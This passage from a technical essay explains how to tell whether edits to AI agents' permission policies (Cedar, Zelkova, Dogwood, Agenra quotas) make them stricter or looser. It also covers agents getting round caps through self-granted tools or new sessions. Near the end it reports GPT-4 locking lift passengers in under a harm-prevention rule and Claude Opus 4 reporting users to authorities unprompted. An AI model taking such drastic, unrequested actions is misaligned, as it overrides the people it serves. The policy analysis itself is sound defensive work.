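AWS built an SMT-based program called Zelkova for its cloud permission system, IAM. IAM rules contain network addresses, dates and, above all, text patterns with wildcards, such as "every file whose name starts with cs240/". Backes and colleagues describe how Zelkova translates all of these into formulas. In one example, they compare two policies for a course folder:

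- Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers.
- Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers.

Only policy Y contains a prohibition, but it is much looser than X. Zelkova proves that Y allows every request that X allows. Unlike X, Y also lets students read a class roster kept in the same folder and lets strangers read the answers.

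In another example, adding one term makes a rule looser, although the term sounds stricter. The original rule lets anyone send messages to a queue if the messages come from a particular source. A variant puts "ForAllValues" in front of that condition. The condition then also holds when a request names no source, so anyone can send messages. Zelkova marks the original as closed to the public and the variant as open.

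Zelkova also lets an organisation compare a policy with a fixed limit instead of its previous version. The limit is a policy that allows everything the organisation will tolerate. In Backes and colleagues' example, a university wants files to be readable only from its own network, so it writes a policy that permits reading from that network and all other actions from anywhere. A department's policy meets the requirement if it allows nothing more. The check needs only one of the two solver questions, and it catches gradual loosening that might look harmless at each edit.

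Wildcards make Zelkova's task PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly. But most policies people write are easy to analyze, and Zelkova answered 99% of one million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds.

The remaining cases can look simple but be hard to solve. Backes and colleagues ask whether any text matches the pattern `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, where the asterisk stands for any characters. The answer is no, because the second pattern is the same except that it doesn't require a `b` right after the `a`. Yet two leading general-purpose solvers, Z3 and CVC4, fail to solve it. AWS wrote an extension specifically for text patterns, which it runs in parallel with the other two, taking the first answer. The extension was the fastest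 in only 525 of two million sampled checks, but these often included cases that the other two would never have finished. Zelkova returns "unknown" if every solver runs out of time or the policy uses a feature it doesn't support.

Backes and colleagues reported in 2018 that AWS ran between a few million and tens of millions of these checks a day, and Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, puts the number at a billion. Most of these checks probably don't compare an edited policy with its earlier version. Zelkova also answers predefined questions, such as whether the public can read a storage folder, and AWS uses it to label folders "Public" or "Not public" in its web interface.

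### Cedar, a language designed for comparison

AWS had to analyse IAM's language as it was because millions of people already used it, but it could design Cedar's language to leave out features that would make comparison unreliable. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that rules have no general loops or side effects, can multiply a number only by a constant, and have limited ways of searching through data. A checking program also compares the rules with a schema, which describes the kinds of user, action and resource that exist and the information each one carries.

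These restrictions make the translation into logic decidable, sound and complete. Decidable means that some procedure can always answer the resulting question. Sound means that if the analysis finds no difference, there is none; an unsound comparison could pass a looser policy as equivalent. Complete means that every difference the analysis finds is real; an incomplete comparison could call a stricter policy incomparable because of a difference that can't occur. Torlak describes Zelkova as sound but not complete.

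Completeness took some effort because Cedar lets users and resources belong to groups, which can belong to larger groups. In a real organisation, two teams can't each be inside the other, but a solver that hasn't been given this fact may produce such an arrangement as a witness. Adding a formula that rules this out for all possible teams would make the problem undecidable, and the solver could fail to return an answer. Cutler and colleagues noticed that any given policy refers to only a limited number of groups, such as the requester's team or the readers of a file, so their translation includes a separate formula for each of these groups and none for the rest.

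When a policy refers to groups, a witness also has to include who belongs to them. Cutler and colleagues use a to-do list application in which any user may create lists and see their own, except that interns may not create them. Suppose someone editing the policy merges the exception into the main rule and accidentally applies it to both creating and seeing lists. The solver's witness is a request by Aaron to see his own lists, along with the fact that he belongs to the interns' team. The old version allows this request, but the new one refuses it. Restricting the exception to creating lists makes the two versions equivalent again.

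They timed the comparison on three sample applications, with one correct and one faulty rewrite of each. Translating and solving together took about 45 to 135 milliseconds, fast enough to run the comparison every time someone saves a policy.

The Cedar Analysis tools, which AWS released in 2025, use these methods. Their comparison program caught the photo-sharing mistake, where a separate forbid rule locked owners out of their own pictures. AWS repairs the policy by moving the exception into an "unless" clause on the rule for public images. The exception then limits only that permission, whereas a forbid rule limits all of them. The program reports that the repaired version is equivalent to the original.

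The tools also look for rules that have no effect, such as a permit rule that another permit rule already covers or that a forbid rule cancels entirely. Finding such a rule can explain why an edit that seemed to loosen the policy came out as "equivalent" in the comparison.

### Checking the program that does the checking

Even if the solver works correctly, a mistake in translating the policies can make its answer wrong. Some details are easy to mistranslate. In Cedar, a rule that produces an error, for example because a calculation exceeds the largest number the language can store, counts as not matching. An error in a prohibition can therefore let a request through. A translation that treated the error as a match would not capture this, and the analysis could report a looser policy as stricter, or the reverse.

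AWS proves that the translation is correct. Torlak's SymCert does this in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs about programs. The central theorem is that a Cedar expression and its translation give equivalent results on equivalent inputs. Torlak reports that, during development, the proofs caught subtle bugs in the translation's simplification steps and error handling.

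SymCert also ensures that a witness describes a possible situation. A solver's output covers infinitely many names and puts every one in some group, while a Cedar request comes with a finite set of records. In an example about an online learning platform, the solver's output makes the course category "All" part of itself. SymCert keeps the solver's answer for everything the policy's decisions depend on and gives all other items no parent groups, which removes the loop. Torlak proves that the repaired witness produces the same decisions.

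The proofs alone took about 500 hours. But once the foundation was built, writing and proving five analyses took only one working day. These included checking whether one policy allows everything that another does and whether two policies are equivalent. New language features need new proofs. When Cedar added dates and times, extending SymCert took eight days. On eight sample applications, a typical question took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve.

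The proofs assume that the solver is correct, and they don't cover the separate Rust version that AWS runs in production. AWS uses daily random tests to check that this version behaves like the proven one, but these tests are strong evidence rather than a proof. Even so, the remaining risk for a Cedar policy probably lies more in the inputs people provide than in how the software compares policies.

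### What a correct comparison depends on

The result of a comparison depends partly on the schema. Cutler and colleagues describe an application for hosting code with two rules, one that lets certain users write to a repository and another that lets the same users sort its incoming issues. Someone merges them into a single rule that covers any action in either category. The two versions are equivalent, but only because neither action has any sub-actions. If a developer adds a new kind of action under "write", the merged rule covers it and the two original rules don't, so the same edit would then make the policy looser. A finding that two policies are equivalent should therefore always include the version of the schema used.

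The comparison also assumes that requests contain the right facts. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi point out that a prohibition fails if the software leaves out information the prohibition depends on. In their log example, a doctor gets access if the request doesn't mention the doctor's role. Similarly, if a database fault makes every account appear unflagged, the refund agent's forbid rule never applies, and comparing the old and new rules won't reveal the fault.

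The formulas also can't show which version the author wanted. The photo-sharing edit was a mistake because the developer meant to change nothing, but another company might lock owners out of private files on purpose during an investigation, and the solver would give the same answer. For this reason, Fisler and colleagues decided that Margrave should not rank one kind of change as worse than another. A change from "deny" to "permit" is often dangerous, but if an edit is meant to publish something, a change from "permit" to "deny" is the one to worry about.

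The comparison is more useful if developers state an edit's intended direction beforehand. If an edit is labeled "tidying only", any witness indicates a mistake. If it is labeled "tighten", only a newly permitted request does. A single witness doesn't show how large the difference is, but counting the permitted requests can help measure it.

### Languages that are too expressive to compare

Many organisations write their rules in languages more flexible than Cedar. Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, is based on Datalog, a logic programming language that can express complicated relationships between data. Cutler and colleagues note that whether two Datalog programs are equivalent is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer correctly for every pair of programs. They conclude that an analyser for Rego would be difficult to build. Fisler and colleagues similarly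 warned in 2005 that comparing policies written as full logic programs could be as hard as comparing ordinary software.

Although the general problem is undecidable, a program can still compare many pairs of policies, and some of the four results are harder to establish than others. If two Datalog programs disagree on some input, a computer that tries inputs one after another will eventually find it, but no procedure can prove agreement for every pair of programs that agree on all inputs. "Incomparable" needs only two witnesses, so in principle a search will establish it whenever it is true. "Stricter", "looser" and "equivalent" each need at least one proof that no witness exists, and these are the results that a reviewer usually hopes for.

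A team that wants provable answers can therefore choose a more limited language, as AWS did, and accept that some rules will be awkward or impossible to write. It could also keep the flexible language and accept "unknown" as the answer for some edits. The better choice depends on how often the team needs the extra flexibility, which it doesn't need for rules like the refund agent's.

### Permissions to change permissions

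So far, the rules have stayed fixed while the agent works. Suppose an edit gives the refund agent a new tool that removes the flag from an account. The solver will correctly report that the policy is looser and give a use of that tool as a witness. This report understates the change, because the agent can now clear the flag and then make a refund that the forbid rule used to block. A tool for editing the rules themselves would be worse. To judge edits like these, a reviewer needs to know what the agent could do after a series of permitted steps.

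*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studied this problem in a simple model. A computer system's permissions form a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that object, such as reading or writing. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give anyone else the right to read it.

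They ask whether some sequence of commands could give a user a particular right to an object, and prove that no algorithm can answer this for every system of this kind. The proof shows that the commands can imitate any computer program, with the table as its memory, so that the right appears only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could predict whether the right appears could then also predict whether any program will stop, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible.

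Harrison and colleagues did find that an algorithm can decide a restricted case, in which each command makes only one change to the table. They concede that such systems are "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the original proof about how hard the restricted case is to compute (*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*).

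This result rules out only a general method that would work for all systems. Harrison and colleagues stress that someone may still be able to prove a particular system safe, and a small system with a few well-chosen commands may be manageable. The comparison of two fixed Cedar policies also remains decidable.

The simplest precaution is to give an agent no tool that changes rules, flags or group memberships, so that it can't change what it is permitted to do. This isn't possible in systems such as Progent, where a model revises the rules during a task, so these systems compare the versions while the agent is running. If an agent does have such a tool, a reviewer can still use the solver to find edits that extend access to it, by checking whether the new version of the policy permits any call to that tool that the old one refused.

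## Rules about sequences of actions and rules that require action

Even an agent that can't change its own rules can do damage through a series of individually permitted steps. A shop may therefore want rules about the whole series, such as a limit on the total refunded in a day. For rules like this, it makes sense to compare traces, which are sequences of actions judged as a whole. If T(P) is the set of traces that a policy P admits, the new policy is stricter when T(new) ⊂ T(old), meaning that it admits only traces the old policy admitted, and not all of them.

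For ordinary Cedar rules, comparing admitted traces gives the same result as comparing permitted sets. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes Cedar's checks as stateless, so the decision on a request doesn't depend on what came before. A policy therefore admits a trace exactly when it permits every request in the trace. The two comparisons can give different results only when an earlier action affects a later decision.

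### How a wider permission can block a task

Earlier actions matter whenever permissions run out. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a policy language in which a permission can have a quota, such as one deletion or two emails. In their main example, an agent may delete two items, A and B, once each. Its policy lists two permissions in this order:

1. one deletion of B
2. one deletion of A

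For each deletion, the software checks the permissions in order and counts the deletion against the first one that covers it and has not been used up. Someone then widens the first permission to "one deletion of A or B".

| Deletions, in order | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | allows both | allows both |
| A, then B | allows both | refuses B |
| A, then A again | refuses the second | allows both |
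| B, then B again | refuses the second | refuses the second |

If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B, so it can't then delete B. But it can now delete A twice, once under each permission. With refunds instead of deletions, it could pay the same customer twice. Each version allows five traces, including the single deletions and the empty trace, but neither set contains the other, so the two versions are incomparable.

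A reviewer who looked only at the wording would see a wider permission and expect a looser policy. A reviewer who tested single deletions, each on a fresh task, would find the versions equivalent, because both allow deleting either A or B on its own. Even a full run of the task would show no change if the agent deleted B first.

A better method of choosing which permission to use up can't solve this in general. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of either A or B, and another allows a single deletion of either A or C. One agent wants to delete A and then B, and another wants to delete A and then C. The two permissions cover either plan, but when the request to delete A arrives, the software has no information about which plan the agent is following. If it uses up the first permission, the agent that needs to delete B is blocked, and if it uses up the second, the agent that needs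 to delete C is blocked.

Shivakumar and colleagues credit this argument to Adam Barth and John Mitchell's 2006 study of digital-rights licences, which limit how often a customer may play a song. In one of Barth and Mitchell's examples, one licence allows a single play of song a, b or c, and a second licence, which has a date limit, allows a single play of d. The player uses dated licences first. If the seller extends the dated licence to cover a as well, a customer who plays a uses up that licence and can no longer play d. Shivakumar and colleagues counted the permitted traces of up to two plays and found that this change raises the number from 11 to 15 but removes one of the original 11, a followed by d.

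### Proving that an edit keeps every workflow

Listing traces works for two deletions, but the number of traces grows very quickly with their length. When Shivakumar and colleagues searched every session of an agent with six tools, the search took 0.8 seconds for sessions of up to six events and over two and a half minutes for sessions of up to eight. They therefore avoid the search where they can and instead prove that T(old) lies inside T(new), which means that the new policy still allows every sequence of calls the old one allowed. The edit is then either equivalent or looser.

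The proof compares the two versions on the same calls. Suppose the edit raises a quota. At the start, each permission in the new version has at least as much quota left as the same permission in the old version. When the old version allows a call, the new version counts it against either the same permission or one higher up the list. If it uses the same permission, both versions lose one unit there. It can use a higher one only if the old version has none of that permission's quota left, so the new version can't end up with less. In both cases the new version allows the call and still has at least as much left for every permission, so the same argument covers the next call and sessions of any length.

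Similar arguments work for adding a permission at the end of the list and for swapping two neighbouring permissions that never cover the same request. For other edits, a program proposes a relation between the old and new quotas, and Lean checks that every call preserves it. The widening in the deletion example fails this check because, after A is deleted, the old version still allows B to be deleted and the new one doesn't.

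Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions to test these checks. Of these, 24 were all the possible orderings of a policy with four permissions, and 27 were edits that changed things like quotas and the items a permission covers. They used a separate program to explore every sequence each version allowed, and found that 21 revisions kept all the workflows and 30 lost at least one. The checks certified all 21 and none of the 30. One of the certified edits removed a permission and another cut that permission's quota, but neither lost a workflow because no request could ever have reached that permission.

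The perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers wrote the edits themselves, and they point out that the collection isn't a representative sample. They also tried one real edit from Dyad, an open-source program for building apps with AI. The edit raised the agent's free quota from five messages to ten, and the checks certified it. But Dyad refunds the quota when a message fails and resets it after a time, while Agenra's model does neither, so the proof covers only successful messages within one period.

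### Keeping workflows and excluding harm

An edit that preserves every workflow may still allow something harmful. Shivakumar and colleagues tested edits to the two deletion permissions against six workflows: deleting A, deleting B, and deleting both in either order, as two calls or as one batch. They also checked whether each new policy allowed a forbidden trace, such as deleting A twice.

| Edit | Workflows kept | Admits a forbidden trace |
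|---|---|---|
| Widen the first permission to "A or B" | 4 of 6 | yes |
| Add a second permission for A | 6 of 6 | yes |
| Remove the permission for A | 1 of 6 | no |
| Swap the two permissions | 6 of 6 | no |

All four combinations of results occur, so the result of one test can't be inferred from the other. The tests also need different information. A program can check for lost workflows by comparing the two versions, but somebody has to specify which traces are forbidden. In another of the paper's examples, an agent looks up Alice's address and emails her the public part of a private report. Allowing two lookups instead of one lets the agent recheck the address, and allowing two emails instead of one lets it send that part twice. Both edits keep every workflow, and you need to know the task to see that the second is a problem.

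Daniel Dougherty and two of Margrave's developers, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, drew a similar distinction in 2006 between safety (nobody gets access they shouldn't have) and availability (people can still get the access they need). Shivakumar and colleagues explain that policies in that work filter the steps that a given environment allows. In Agenra, an edit can also change which permission a call uses up, and therefore what the agent can do next.

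A reviewer who knows whether an edit made the policy stricter or looser can skip one of the two tests. If the old policy admitted no forbidden trace, a stricter one won't either. A looser policy still admits every workflow the old one did. If the old and new policies are incomparable, the reviewer has to run both tests.

### Dogwood and the $5,000 cap

Quotas are not the only rules that depend on past actions. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions on what an agent has already done. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* lists the main conditions: whether something happened within a certain period, how many times it happened, how many different values it involved, and what the amounts add up to. AgentCore's rule that an agent may sell shares only after a recent approval is written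 in Dogwood.

According to AWS, AgentCore logs the events in each session. It records a permitted action that completes as a "response" and an action that the policy refuses as an "error". Rules can also refer to the agent's requests. Each condition names the kind of event it must match, and choosing the wrong kind can stop the rule from working.

In AWS's example, a policy limits an agent's transfers to a total of $5,000, and the agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. Suppose the software adds each new transfer to the total so far and refuses the transfer if the new total is above $5,000.

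| Transfer | Total if the rule sums responses | Total if the rule sums requests |
|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $2,000, allow | $2,000, allow |
| Second $2,000 | $2,000, allow | $4,000, allow |
| Third $2,000 | $2,000, allow | $6,000, refuse |

The software makes these decisions before any of the transfers has completed, so a rule that sums responses starts from zero each time, and $6,000 leaves the account.

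Changing "response" to "request" in this rule makes the policy stricter. Every completed transfer began as a request, so the request total is never lower than the response total, and the new rule refuses everything the old one did. It also refuses something the old rule allowed, as the example of three simultaneous transfers shows. A tester who waited for each transfer to finish before sending the next would see no difference, because the third transfer would then bring either total to $6,000.

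The stricter rule can also block legitimate work. If a $3,000 transfer fails at the bank and the agent tries again, the requests add up to $6,000 and the software blocks the second attempt, even though no money has moved.

A one-word difference like this is easy to introduce without noticing. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a tool that translates English documents into Dogwood rules. A sentence such as "transfers may not exceed $5,000 in total" doesn't mention requests or responses, so the tool or its user has to choose between them. Agenra's proofs wouldn't expose a bad choice, because they assume calls arrive one at a time.

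### What counts as one sequence

The results also depend on where a trace begins and ends. In AgentCore, a temporal rule can refer only to events from the same session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count. An agent with a $5,000 cap could therefore transfer $15,000 if its operator's code opened three sessions. Comparing two policies within a single session would not reveal this, so a reviewer who cares about the total per customer or per day has to compare traces that span sessions.

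Editing the policy can have the same effect as opening a new session. When an administrator adds or updates a temporal rule, AgentCore ends the open sessions that depend on such rules, and the agent has to start again with an empty history. Suppose the agent has transferred $5,000, the most it can transfer in one session, when the administrator lowers the cap to $4,000. The new policy is stricter, but the agent can transfer another $4,000 in its new session, for a total of $9,000. Without the edit, the agent would have had to open a new session itself to transfer more than $5,000.

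### How much automatic comparison survives

InfoQ reports that AWS created Dogwood as a separate language, instead of adding its conditions on history to Cedar, because Cedar's automated analysis doesn't cover them. Teams that use only plain Cedar rules still get the proofs that analysis provides.

The difficulty comes from the number of possible histories. Before Cedar makes a decision, Dogwood's software works out whether the temporal condition holds and passes the answer to Cedar as one more fact about the request. A solver could treat this fact like any other, but it would have no information about how the fact was derived. In the $5,000 example, it would treat "the responses are over the limit" and "the requests are over the limit" as unrelated, so that either could be true without the other. It would then find an apparent witness in each direction and classify the edit as incomparable,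 although the edit is stricter. To get the right answer, the solver would have to reason about session logs of any length.

Some edits avoid this problem. If an edit only lowers the limit on a single transfer, leaving the temporal conditions unchanged, a solver can treat each condition as an unknown with the same value in both versions. If the new version never permits a request that the old one refuses, whatever values the unknowns take, then it allows no new sequences of actions.

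Other developers want both provable comparison and rules about history. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, lists decidable policy comparison and a path to temporal policies among the reasons for adopting Cedar in OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining agents. Judging by Dogwood, OpenShell will probably have to give up some provable comparison to support temporal policies.

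AWS has since released a preview of Greenlight, a service that does analyse sequences. A language model drafts rules from a company's documents, and automated reasoning checks them before they take effect. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson explains that a solver checks every order in which the agent could call its tools for rule violations, and that rules can depend on what has already happened in the task. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that Greenlight looks for combinations of access that together allow something unintended. It should find, for example, an agent that can both read customer files and send emails. Dickson also notes that some questions get no conclusive answer, and that the proofs hold only if the tools correctly report what they did.

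So automated reasoning about sequences is possible, at least for some rules. But searching for a path that breaks a rule only tests one version of a policy against a requirement. To tell whether an edit makes a policy stricter or looser, a reviewer needs to know whether either version allows a sequence that the other refuses. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that Greenlight shows teams which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block. This helps somewhat with half of the question, because teams can find workflows that the change would break. Recorded calls are much less useful for finding dangers that the change would introduce, because an agent has little reason to try things that its old policy refused.

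### Why a duty is different

All of these rules stop an agent from doing something. Edit (d) to the refund policy instead requires the agent to report suspected fraud. An agent that does nothing complies with any set of permissions and prohibitions, but it can break a duty to act.

If the shop adds only the duty, the permitted set stays the same, so a solver that compares permitted sets will classify the edit as equivalent. Comparing traces shows that the duty rules out every session in which the agent suspects fraud and doesn't report it. If the agent was already free to send reports, it now has fewer ways to comply, so the policy is stricter.

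The refund agent wasn't free to send them, however. Its policy refuses everything except refunds, so when the agent suspects fraud, it can't comply with the new duty unless the shop also gives it permission to report. With that permission, the comparison looks like this:

| Session | Original policy | Edit (d) plus permission to report |
|---|---|---|
| No suspicion, no report | complies | complies |
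| Suspicion, no report | complies | breaks the duty |
| Suspicion, report | refuses the report | complies |
| No suspicion, report | refuses the report | allows the report |

The edit is incomparable, because it rules out the session in the second row and admits those in the last two. The last row is included because permission software can't detect what a model suspects. The agent can therefore report anybody, including a customer an attacker has framed with planted text, unless the shop can tie the permission to a recorded fact, such as an alarm from a fraud-screening tool.

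Duties also mean that a reviewer has to compare finished sessions rather than partial ones. With only permissions and prohibitions, a policy that allows a trace also allows every initial part of it. But if the agent has a duty to report fraud, the session complies only once the agent has sent the report, so the same session cut off a minute earlier looks like a violation.

### Turning a duty into a prohibition

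Software that can only allow or refuse requests can't make an agent act. If a rule requires an agent to send a report but sets no deadline, the agent can't definitely break the rule during the session, because it could still send the report later. According to InfoQ, AWS plans for Dogwood to support rules about what must eventually happen, so the current version doesn't have them.

The shop can partly replace the duty to report fraud with a prohibition. If a fraud-screening tool records its alarms in the session log, a rule could forbid all refunds after an alarm until the agent files a report. This rule only removes traces, so adding it to a policy that already permits reports can't make the policy looser. But it doesn't impose the duty to report, because an agent can comply by stopping work after the alarm and never reporting the fraud.

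By contrast, a duty in the agent's instructions can get the model to act, but the model decides when the duty applies and how far to go in fulfilling it.

### A duty to prevent harm

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model taking drastic action under a rule that requires it to prevent harm. The researchers gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the role of a robot that operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or, "through inaction", let them come to harm. Earlier passengers had told the robot about a deadly virus and a government order to stay indoors. A couple who seemed not to know about this then got in and insisted on going to the lobby. The model shut the doors and locked them in for their own safety. When the researchers told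 it that some time had passed, it let them out, on the grounds that keeping them there might now do more harm than good.

The First Law combines a prohibition on injuring people with a duty to prevent harm. Suppose a developer starts with the prohibition alone and then adds the duty. The robot now has fewer ways to comply, since it may no longer stand by while someone walks into danger. Under the definition for traces, the edit is stricter if it permits nothing new. But the duty gives the robot a reason to confine people, which the prohibition alone did not. It also gives the robot more grounds to disobey passengers, because the Second Law requires robots to obey humans unless an order conflicts with the First. A passenger's request to go to the lobby can now conflict with the duty to prevent harm.

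This was a single staged conversation with a model that is now old, and He and colleagues didn't repeat it without the words about inaction, so it can't prove that the duty caused the decision. They use it to show that compliance depends on how a model interprets a rule. They also mention a case closer to edit (d). Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it judged their behaviour seriously immoral, although the company had not explicitly told it to. He and colleagues suggest that a vague principle about reducing risks to humanity might encourage such behaviour, but acknowledge that a causal link is hard to establish.

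An agent can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing, but a duty can conflict with a prohibition. If one rule requires the agent to report fraud and another forbids it to disclose customer data, it may be unable to comply with both. The set of compliant traces for that session is then empty, which formally makes the policy as strict as possible. In practice the agent will still do something, and the model determines which rule it breaks. The comparison can't predict which one, so the result "stricter" is of little use to the people affected.

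### Duties attached to permissions

Duties are easier to compare when they are attached to a permission, as they usually are in formal languages for companies' privacy policies. For example, a hospital's policy might let it send a patient's record to an insurer, provided it deletes its working copy within 30 days. The decision on a request then covers both whether the hospital may send the record and what it must do if it does.

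To compare two versions, an analyst must order the duties as well as the decisions, and can use logical implication to do so. Anyone who deletes the copy within 7 days has also deleted it within 30, so the 7-day duty is at least as strong. If the new policy permits only requests that the old one permitted, and attaches a duty at least as strong to each of them, then anything the hospital does that complies with the new policy also complies with the old one.

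In many pairs of duties, neither implies the other. For example, if an edit replaces the 30-day deletion duty with a duty to notify the patient, the two versions are incomparable. Ranking them requires deciding whether patients gain more from deletion or from notification, which is the same kind of judgement as choosing weights for different harms.

The refund agent's duty to report fraud doesn't fit this scheme well. The hospital can avoid the duty to delete by not sending the record, so that duty works like a condition on using the permission. But the duty to report begins when the agent becomes suspicious, and it applies whatever the agent does next, even if it refuses the refund.

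### Stricter on whom, and protecting whom

The meaning of "stricter" is often clear enough for a prohibition. Lowering the refund limit, for example, restricts the agent and protects the shop's money, and people usually have the shop in mind. A duty restricts the agent by requiring it to act, often on somebody else, so the description has to include who is restricted and who is meant to be protected.

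| Edit | Stricter on | Meant to protect | Who might be worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete records within 7 days instead of 30 | the hospital | patients | patients who later need the record to settle a dispute |
| Edit (d), report suspected fraud | the refund agent | the shop | customers whom the agent reports by mistake |
| Add a duty to prevent harm | the lift robot | passengers | passengers whom it locks in |

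In the lift, the people who lost their freedom were the ones the duty was meant to protect. A developer who announced that edit as "stricter safety rules" would be right about the robot's obligations, but a passenger could reasonably say it gave the robot more power over people.

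## Why rules in ordinary language often have no single direction of change

The lift robot's laws were in ordinary English, as most instructions for agents are, and the model locked the couple in because of how it read the word "harm". When so much depends on the reader, it is hard to say what a policy permits, let alone whether a new version permits less. Comparing permitted sets requires:

- a fixed list of possible cases
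- a single reading of each rule
- a default for cases that no rule covers
- a fixed order of priority for rules that conflict

Cedar supplies all four, but a system prompt or behaviour specification may supply none of them.

### Missing defaults and priorities

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classroom policy that "students cannot use AI for their homework". A student uses AI to quiz herself on the course material, which the policy doesn't forbid but doesn't clearly allow either. Suppose the school adds a sentence permitting students to quiz themselves with AI. This edit makes the policy looser if students previously needed permission for any use of AI, but changes nothing if they were already free to do whatever the policy didn't forbid.

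Conflicts between principles can also leave an edit without a single direction. As He and colleagues note, an instruction to be as helpful as possible to the user often clashes with safety rules. If an editor moves "protect privacy" above "be helpful" in a list of principles, an agent that follows the first principle that applies becomes stricter about personal data, while one that weighs all the principles together doesn't change. Asimov gave his laws an explicit order, but that didn't settle whether confining the passengers counted as harming them.

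### Open texture

Even a careful writer can't list every case in advance. In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann made this point about language in general, under the name "open texture". As Margalit explains in *Open Texture*, Waismann argued that no set of rules can settle how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because nobody can foresee them all. One of Waismann's examples is a substance that passes every known test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. The existing use of the word "gold" doesn't determine whether the substance is gold.

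Philosophers still dispute the details of open texture. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* traces the idea to Wittgenstein and criticises Waismann for treating it as the possibility of vagueness. For comparing policies, it matters only that some future cases will have no settled answer.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea of open texture into the study of law. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is doubtful whether it covers roller skates or a child's toy car. Hart distinguished a rule's core of clear cases from its fringe of doubtful ones. An edit to a rule can have a plain effect on the core and an uncertain one on the fringe.

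An agent's tools often create doubtful cases. Suppose an instruction forbids the refund agent to contact customers at night. Its author was thinking of emails and phone calls, but the shop later adds a tool that posts notes on an order page, where customers can read them. A Cedar rule either covers this tool or doesn't, so a reviewer can work out whether adding it loosens the policy. With the English instruction, the reviewer first has to decide whether posting a note counts as contacting a customer.

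### Rules and standards

Edit (c), which replaces "$500" with "a reasonable amount", turns what lawyers call a rule into what they call a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a law that gets its content before people act, and a standard as one that gets its content afterwards, when somebody judges what they did. The $500 limit exists before the customer asks for a refund, but the limit on a reasonable refund exists only once the model, or a manager reviewing its work, has decided the case.

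Kaplow treats this as separate from how detailed a law is. A page of instructions about loyal customers, faulty goods and late deliveries can still be a standard if the agent has to judge how much each factor counts. So making a policy longer doesn't necessarily make it easier to compare.

Standards have advantages. With a $500 limit, the agent has to refuse a $510 refund to a customer who deserves it, while a sensible agent told to refund "a reasonable amount" would pay it. But when edit (c) is made, the reviewer is comparing a set of permitted refunds that already exists with one that the agent will determine later.

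### A test that covers every reading

Some edits have a clear direction even though nobody can say exactly what either version permits. Suppose the shop changes "refund a reasonable amount" to "refund a reasonable amount if the customer has a receipt". People may disagree about whether $300 is reasonable, but the new wording permits fewer refunds under any reading of "reasonable".

The comparison of permitted sets can be extended to cover such edits. A reading r is one reasonable way of applying the rules to cases. It settles what the vague words cover, what happens where the text is silent, and which rule prevails in a conflict. If A_r(P) is the set of requests that policy P permits on reading r, then an edit is:

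- definitely stricter if A_r(new) ⊂ A_r(old) for every reasonable reading r
- definitely looser if A_r(new) ⊃ A_r(old) for every reasonable reading r

If the readings give different results, the direction depends on the reader. An edit can also have no direction on any reading. Edit (b) would be incomparable on every reading even if it were written in plain English, because its limits are all in dollars.

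This test uses supervaluation, which Kit Fine applied to vague terms in 1975 and which is now a standard philosophical account of them. Nobody can name the exact height at which a person becomes tall, so the account considers every acceptable place to draw the line. A sentence is true if it is true for every such line, false if it is false for every such line, and otherwise neither. "If Bob is tall and Ann is taller than Bob, then Ann is tall" is true on this account, even if nobody can say whether Bob is tall. Likewise, "The new policy is stricter" is true if it holds on every acceptable reading of the policy's vague terms.

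The sentence about Bob and Ann is only guaranteed to be true if "tall" has the same meaning throughout. Similarly, words that appear in both versions of a policy must be read the same way in both. Suppose a reader took $200 as the limit of a reasonable refund in the old version and $400 in the new one. The new version would then permit a $300 refund with a receipt, which the old one would refuse. If readings could shift like this, one of two identical policies could count as looser than the other.

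A solver can carry out the test if somebody first translates the wording into logic and leaves the vague words undefined. The translation is the harder step and requires most of the judgement. Let R mean that a refund is reasonable and C that the customer has a receipt. The old version permits a refund when R holds, and the new one when R and C both hold. No definition of R makes the new formula true and the old one false, so the edit is never looser. It is stricter if at least one reasonable refund lacks a receipt.

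### Five edits under the test

The table shows the test's results for edit (c) and four other common kinds of change. We assume that in the first row the agent may make only the refunds described, and that in the other rows it may do anything its instructions don't forbid.

| Old wording | New wording | Results on different readings | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund amounts under $500 | Refund a reasonable amount | all four | depends on the reader |
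| You must not refund flagged accounts | You should avoid refunding flagged accounts | equivalent or looser | never stricter |
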